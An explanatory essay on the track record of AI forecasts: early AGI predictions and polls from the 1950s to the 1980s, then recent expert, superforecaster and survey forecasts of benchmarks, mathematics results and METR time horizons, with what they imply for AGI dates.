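People who expect an intelligence explosion think physical work will be automated last, with robots designed by AI far better than human engineers. Erdil instead thinks AI must automate much of the economy, including chip production, before there is enough computation and data for progress to accelerate sharply. On his view, slow progress in automating factories would delay even an AGI that does only mental work.

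## The record of long-range AI predictions

AI researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and some people discount every early date for AGI because those predictions have always been wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), working for Open Philanthropy, traced many of the old predictions to their original sources. Several were as overconfident as people remember, but others were milder in context, and a magazine reporter may have made one up.

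### What the founders predicted

The table lists some of the best-known predictions. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and Herbert Simon presented early results there. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who wrote about machines that design better machines.

| Who | Year | What they predicted | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth organizers | 1955 | A significant advance on at least one problem in AI | End of summer 1956 | Meager direct results, by McCarthy's account |
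| Simon | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Good | 1962 | An explosion of machine intelligence | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Did not happen |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Did not happen, and Minsky denied saying it |
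| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1981 | Intelligent computers | Early 1990s | Ended without them |

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to work on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They did not promise human-level AI in a summer, but even their modest hope was too high. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that most people came only for short periods, did "no real joint work" and carried on with what they had already been doing. However, one of Minsky's suggestions led to a program that proved geometry theorems by 1959.

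Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be capable within 20 years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. This defense is only partly convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage over machines that are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon's remark softens his forecast about employment but not his claim about what machines could do, which was badly wrong.

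In 1962 Good guessed a date of 1978, which was 16 years away. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. His date had moved by twice as many years as had passed, so he had become more cautious.

Minsky published his 1967 prediction himself. The more famous one comes from a much less reliable source, the reporter Brad Darrach's 1970 article in *Life*. Minsky denied saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky had an obvious reason to disown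 an embarrassing forecast, but the source is so poor that it is safer to leave the quotation out of any count of failed predictions.

Other prominent scientists expressed doubt at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had begun by saying he was no expert, replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no date.

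Muehlhauser thinks he could have been swept up in the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He was guessing with decades of hindsight.

### The boom of the 1980s

Governments had begun to cut AI funding by the time the early deadlines arrived. In 1966 an American committee saw no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text, and the US government canceled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

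AI funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. By 1986, one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with research programs of their own.

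The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s. Its engineers had built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but not machines that could converse and reason like people. Expert systems had also disappointed. An essay on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's website describes them as extremely brittle outside the narrow range of situations their rules cover.

The project missed its goals, but its failure is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power, and none had much to do with expert systems. Senior researchers also warned against excessive hopes. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984,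 near the height of the boom, because they feared that the field would lose its funding again if those hopes were disappointed.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field (Powell, 2023, *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*). He had first given the questionnaire to a small meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, with one copy for the first day and another for the last.

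*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) presented the results only as a graph, with no numbers in the text. Müller and Bostrom later printed the values 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 and labeled them percentages. But these values add up to 62, and no whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 17% (11 people are 16% and 12 are 18%). The values are almost certainly head counts from the 62 or so people who answered the question.

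| Years until computers show adult human intelligence | People | Share of the 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) also supports this reading. It contains a table of what appears to be the same data, from which Muehlhauser gives 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. Those percentages fit 16, 19 and 25 people out of 60, and the 19 and 25 match the values from Michie's graph exactly.

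Of the 62 respondents, 44 (71%) chose 50 years or more. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. That figure is approximate because respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years would have had to choose between 20 and 50.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that almost three-quarters of the predictions Michie collected in 1972 had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year mark passed in 2022, so 37 of the 62 respondents gave dates that were too early, and only the 25 who said "more than 50 years" can still be right. As a group, the researchers were too optimistic, but far less so than Simon had been in 1960. The median wait they predicted was longer than in almost every survey since, which fits poorly with Powell's description of Michie's approach to forecasting as typical of an AI establishment known for overoptimistic projections. Michie wrote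 that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

Grace also pointed out that Michie's respondents far outnumber the 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the best-known collection. Judging the period by its famous quotations therefore means relying on a handful of people, most of whom chose to speak in public. But the poll can't show that Simon was unusual when he made his forecast. No poll of researchers from 1960 is known, and by 1972 they had seen a decade of setbacks. They may have been as hopeful as Simon at first and then changed their minds.

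### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of the record. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a survey. If people had given dates only for AI below or above human level, he used those dates unadjusted.

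Under these rules, a survey of dozens of people has the same weight as one magazine article. Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists counts as one forecast, though it may have been counted twice, because Grace found that the collection seems to include it under two different names.

The forecasts varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between experts were common. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's career. They had no direct evidence for that motive.

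They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's likely date of death for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of that date, so the law seems to be false.

The claim that drew the most attention was that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, which suggested that expertise was useless here. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how someone had reached a prediction. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion, so an AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument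 counted as a non-expert.

The label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Five people, including Good, Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both of the groups being compared. The "experts" included Darrach, the *Life* reporter, but not Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of general intelligence.

Armstrong then compared four real groups, using an edited version of the data:

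| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AI researchers outside the AGI community were much less likely than futurists to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and people outside all of these fields were the least likely. The groups clearly differ, although some are very small. This difference removes the evidence that experts forecast no better than non-experts, but it does not show that they forecast better, and nobody can compare the groups' accuracy until AGI arrives.

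After the correction, the forecasts still disagree widely and still do not fit the Maes-Garreau law, because neither finding depends on who was an expert. The cluster remains but is weaker. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". In the original data, 36% of the forecasts fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, while in the edited data the same share is spread over 10 to 25 years.

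The cluster may also reflect where people looked for predictions. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organization that sponsored the search had ties to the last two. Polls do not show a constant wait of about 20 years. The median wait was 50 years in Michie's poll, 45 years in the 2016 survey of conference authors, and 37 years in the 2022 survey.

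### Why long-range forecasts go wrong

Forecasters of AGI may wait decades to learn whether they were right, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala summarize research from many fields showing that experts tend to do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and on problems they can divide into parts, but badly on unique tasks without feedback. This research is substantial, but applying it to AI dates is an inference from other fields. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) agrees that AI looks like a bad case for expert prediction, but says the group has not investigated how much worse forecasts become under such conditions.

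Kruel's interviews are direct evidence that forecasters have different events in mind. Asked about machines "roughly as good as humans", the AI researcher Pei Wang took the phrase to mean machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people, even if they behave differently. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, replaced the question with one about machines that can do around 80% of human jobs. Nobody would have noticed this difference in a short survey. Such confusion helps explain why forecasts are so far apart, but not why the early forecasts gave dates that were too soon.

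Nobody has built an AGI, so forecasters have no earlier case to measure. Armstrong and Sotala argue that this matters most if AGI needs new ideas, because people can often estimate how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but not when someone will have an insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then more than 150 years old. They wrote that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know insight is unpredictable. Mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas forecasters don't know what any new ideas AGI might need would be.

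The idea that optimists are more likely to enter the field has better support than most explanations of bias. AGI researchers chose dates 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did. At the conferences that Gruetzemacher and his co-authors surveyed in 2018, people interested in human-level AI also gave earlier dates. AI Impacts guessed that choosing such people as forecasters makes the median date about two decades earlier. The comparisons between groups don't show which group is right, or whether people join the field because they are optimistic or become optimistic because of what they learn there.

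People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to announce it. AI Impacts estimates, again as a guess, that this makes publicly stated predictions earlier by less than a decade. The difference between Michie's poll and the famous quotations fits this explanation, but most of the quotations are older than the poll, so some of the difference could be because opinions changed over time.

Many early researchers also assumed that their existing methods would be enough. Some believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Others found that programs that solved small problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Early researchers also underestimated how much computing power they would need. The Dartmouth organizers wrote that the major obstacle was a lack of good programs, not of machine capacity.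 In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. That machine did about 12,000 additions a second, and Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing power is around 80 billion times as much.

Forecasts based on current methods can also be too pessimistic. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. Today's leading AI systems are more complex neural networks.

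Reliance on existing methods is a well-supported explanation for the failures of the 1960s, because some people identified the problem in advance. In 1961 Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Muehlhauser judges that Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the field's methods was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. These early criticisms are better evidence than hindsight because, according to *AI prediction case study 1*, which examines the Dartmouth proposal, people tend to see past events as inevitable and to think everyone at the time should have known. Whether today's forecasters also rely too heavily on existing methods is conjecture.

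### What the failures imply about current dates

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failed predictions in their data, and all of them had named dates that had already passed. If AGI arrives in 2040, the 2016 survey's forecast of 2061 will have been 21 years too late, but no count made before 2040 could have included that error. Past failures therefore don't show that today's forecasts are also too early, because every failure so far would be an early one even if most forecasters were too pessimistic.

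People have reached some narrower goals earlier than forecast. In 2012 a reader commenting on *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's online summary of the same data, expected computers to master the board game Go by about 2030. A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Since then, several other forecasts with checkable dates have also proved too late.

Simon's deadline passed without machines that could do all human work, but that does not show that any particular later date is right, whether 2028, 2060 or 2200. It does count against his forecasting method and against anyone who still uses it. In 1982 a writer in *Fortune*, whom Muehlhauser quotes, warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they are on the way to real machine intelligence. People who extrapolate benchmark scores to AGI could be making a similar mistake. They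 have far more data than Simon had, but they still have to assume that the tests measure most of what AGI requires.

The years without AGI are also evidence. Davidson's model uses 70 years of failed attempts to estimate a 13% chance of AGI by 2080. A forecaster who starts from that estimate and lowers it further because Simon and Minsky were wrong counts much of the same evidence twice.

Some commenters on *AI timeline predictions* wanted to compare AGI with other technologies that always seem decades away. One suggested flying cars and asked for more examples, and another added nuclear fusion and space colonization. The first commenter thought spaceflight was a poor match for AGI because forecasts of it had converged in the 1940s and 1950s as rockets improved. Someone else listed hopes of abundance that came true, such as mass production and artificial fertilizer. The result of the comparison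 depends on which technologies are chosen, and choosing them requires a view about how close AGI is. One commenter concluded that it was best to ignore all the predictions as noise. Another replied that people who do this usually end up trusting their own guess, which is no more reliable than the experts'.

Moving a forecast date later makes sense when there is a specific reason to think its source is biased. AI Impacts' estimates would justify adding a decade or two to a date that an AGI enthusiast volunteers in public, but much less to the results of a survey that approached people without regard to their interest in AGI.

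General unreliability calls for a different correction. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that it is a reason to increase the uncertainty in any forecast dramatically, which means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. Ines, the invented forecaster, gives 2050 as her 50% year, 24 years from the end of 2026. Her 10% year, 2032, is a quarter as far away, and her 90% year, 2110, is three and a half times as far away. If she concludes from the record that forecasts like hers are often wrong by larger factors, and allows for a factor of six in each direction, her 10% year becomes 2030 and her 90% year becomes 2170, while her 50% year stays at 2050. She then gives a higher probability both to a wait of more than a century and to AGI arriving within the next few years.

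## Recent AI forecasts that can be scored

The researchers, superforecasters and panelists who gave dates such as 2047 or 2060 for AGI have also forecast exam results, games, benchmark scores and mathematical proofs. Many of those forecasts can now be scored, though the AGI dates cannot be yet.

One result rarely proves a probability wrong. If Ines, the invented forecaster, gives each of ten events a 10% chance, about one of them should happen. If all ten happen, her probabilities were probably too low, but the evidence against her is weaker if the events were related. AI events often are, because a single better model can raise scores on many tests at once.

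### Tasks from the researcher surveys

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. For eight of the tasks, the table gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be able to do the task.

| Task | 50% year, asked in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
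| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but apparently not yet at that speed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but it used data from the game instead of video |
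| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam that includes essays in 2023 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best student got 90 |
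| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI proved many important results in 2026, mostly on questions people had posed |

The poker forecast was almost exactly right, and the programming and essay forecasts were about three years too late. The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late, and the theorem forecast was more than 30 years too late if the results of 2026 count. The laundry forecast appears to have been too early, because robots still seem to be slower than shop staff more than four years after the forecast date.

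The StarCraft forecast is hard to score because, in the later surveys, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year, whether or not it chose to. DeepMind might have been able to train a video-only player by 2022 but chosen to work on other things. The table can therefore wrongly make a forecast look too early, but not too late, since a task that somebody has performed was certainly feasible.

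Researchers became more cautious about most of these tasks after 2016. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the original dates with those from 2022 and 2023, and 15 had moved later. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because the later surveys repeated tasks that AI could arguably do already, and respondents who are asked how many years a task will take can't name a year in the past. The dates forecast in 2016 for poker, laundry and StarCraft had all passed by October 2023, so they could only move later. That accounts for only a few of the 15. Most of the shift seems to have been real caution, and it came just as language models were starting to improve quickly.

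### Theorems before best sellers

In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling novel by the early 2030s. They expected it to produce publishable theorems, or to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, about 20 years after that.

Chatbots probably explain this order. Among respondents who named years, the average expected wait for AI to write the novel fell by about six years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the wait for theorems did not fall. Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers before calculating the six-year drop. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it wrote fluent prose but still made mistakes in arithmetic.

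AI made major advances first in mathematics, and very quickly, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

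Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that it was valid. No AI-written novel appears to have reached the best-seller list so far.

A strict judge could still count both of the 2023 mathematical tasks as unachieved. Grace and colleagues asked about solving a long-standing problem "without more input from humans", whereas Alpöge guided the search. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The unit distance result fits the wording better. The other task required AI to devise its theorems as well as prove them, and the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. But it would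 be very surprising if AI took another 20 years to meet these requirements, so the researchers' dates look far too late even on a strict reading.

The researchers had misjudged which skills would be hard for a machine to learn. A computer can check a proof or a program automatically, so developers can have a model try millions of times and reinforce whatever works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. It is harder to apply to tasks such as writing a novel that sells, where success is vague or slow to confirm and can't be checked automatically.

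### A Millennium problem by 2040

LEAP's panelists forecast the same kind of event much closer to the time. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 81%, while a tenth of the experts said 95% or more and another tenth said 10% or less. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that the rest needed new concepts that current AI could not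 invent. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

OpenAI solved Navier-Stokes about a year after the survey closed, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The median expert had given such an event a 60% chance of happening within 15 years, and in substance it happened twice in 15 months.

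The forecasts for 2027 will probably still turn out to be right because of how the question defines "solved". Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Neither solution can meet those conditions before late 2028. Even someone who had known in 2025 exactly what would happen in 2026 should therefore have answered nearly 0% for 2027.

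Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. He took Hassabis's statement seriously and suspected that his sense of which problems are hard might mislead him about machines. Other panelists may have given low figures for 2030 because of the two-year wait, especially as the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognize the one earlier solution, but the wait can't explain much of their doubt about 2040.

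Recent successes did not convince everyone that another would soon follow. Williams reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave only a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### The tournament's resolved questions

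By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these were about AI test results, and AI did better on all four than the forecasters had thought likely.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
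| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the figures in each column would give a combined probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which would favor the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If all four results had a single cause, they would count as one observation and favor the experts' view by only a factor of two to four. The true factor is probably closer to that range than to 65, because the same language models did well on all of these tests.

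Even so, the experts' average probability was only 24.6%, so they too expected much slower progress than occurred. Their AGI date was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters', and these results suggest that they were at least right to choose an earlier date.

The forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so general pessimism about technology can't explain why they were wrong about AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they captured.

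Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did worse than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. This is only mildly encouraging for models that extrapolate AI's progress, because some of the rules' success came on questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly, and AGI belongs in neither category.

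### Coding tests and time horizons

In late 2025, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The experts were too cautious, but by less than the percentages suggest. The rise from 7% to 33%, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, was a rise from one problem solved to five on a test of only 15. According to a note below the institute's report, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not always the same one, and had solved three between them. GPT-5.2's five is a much smaller step up from that combined total.

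In its spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate. METR fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It is shorter than the more widely quoted 50% horizon because it requires a higher success rate.

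The best 80% horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The final answer can't be lower than that result, because the question asks for the longest horizon any model reaches by the end of the year. The longest horizon has probably already passed the experts' median. In June, METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of the Mythos preview, and METR could not establish an upper limit for its abilities.

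If the 80% horizon doubled every four months after May, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier results, it would pass eight hours in late October and reach about 12 hours by the end of December. This is an extrapolation, but it makes earlier forecasts look late. The median expert had given even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

Ajeya Cotra also underestimated progress on the same measure. On 14 January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though this measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

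Intervals become this wide when a test has too few hard tasks left. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described an expanded set as nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements and reported that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters who were too cautious may therefore never learn exactly how far off they were.

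### Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030

Not every group underestimated the benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than most researchers or superforecasters did. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what actually happened.

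| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
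| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on machine learning and mathematics, too high on software, and too low on security and computer use. Errors in both directions are consistent with the forecasters having no overall bias.

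The respondents' errors were larger outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, partly because the starting value was out of date. The companies' actual annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling from the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion.

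The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. They apparently expected people who follow AI less closely than they do to start worrying about it too, but public concern about technology hardly grew.

### Should these errors change AGI dates?

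A forecaster can be badly wrong about a particular task and still be right about when AGI arrives. High-level machine intelligence, as Grace and colleagues define it, arrives only when machines can do every task. Suppose Ines expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and to perform surgery, the last task, in 2050. If AI proves such theorems in 2026, her date for every task is still 2050 unless her mistake about mathematics gives her a reason to change her date for surgery.

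A forecaster may learn something about her AGI forecast from how her benchmark forecast turned out, because both probably depended on her general sense of how fast AI improves. Suppose she thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, or slow, with a 15% chance. Her overall probability of AGI by 2040 is then 37.5%. If she sees a benchmark result that was four times as likely under fast progress as under slow, her probability of fast progress rises to 80%, and her probability of AGI by 2040 rises to 51%. If the result was only one and a half times as likely under fast progress, her probability of AGI by 2040 rises to 42%.

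A surprising benchmark score should move an AGI date only to the extent that people with early and late dates expected different scores. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but their forecasts were very slightly less accurate than those of respondents who expected it later. The survey included few real skeptics, so we can't tell from it how accurate someone with a date of 2080 would have been.

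The XPT also gives no reason to think that picking the best short-range forecasters would settle the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. That analysis covered catastrophe, not AGI arrival dates, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

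Some forecasters with late AGI dates expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and don't think the rise matters much. Epoch AI describes how much benchmark gains matter as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Someone who shares Erdil's view can see a perfect score on a coding test without changing their AGI date, because the test has clear instructions and quick feedback, and most jobs have neither.

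Recent evidence partly supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of benchmarks. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

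The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with a long wait for AGI. Customers pay for AI because it is useful to them, and these very optimistic forecasters underestimated revenue more than any other measure. But revenue started from a tiny base, and $30.4 billion is only 0.15% of Erdil's $20 trillion figure for all remote work. One year of very fast growth is weak evidence about whether growth will slow long before AI can do all of that work.

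The next large set of XPT questions can be scored in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.
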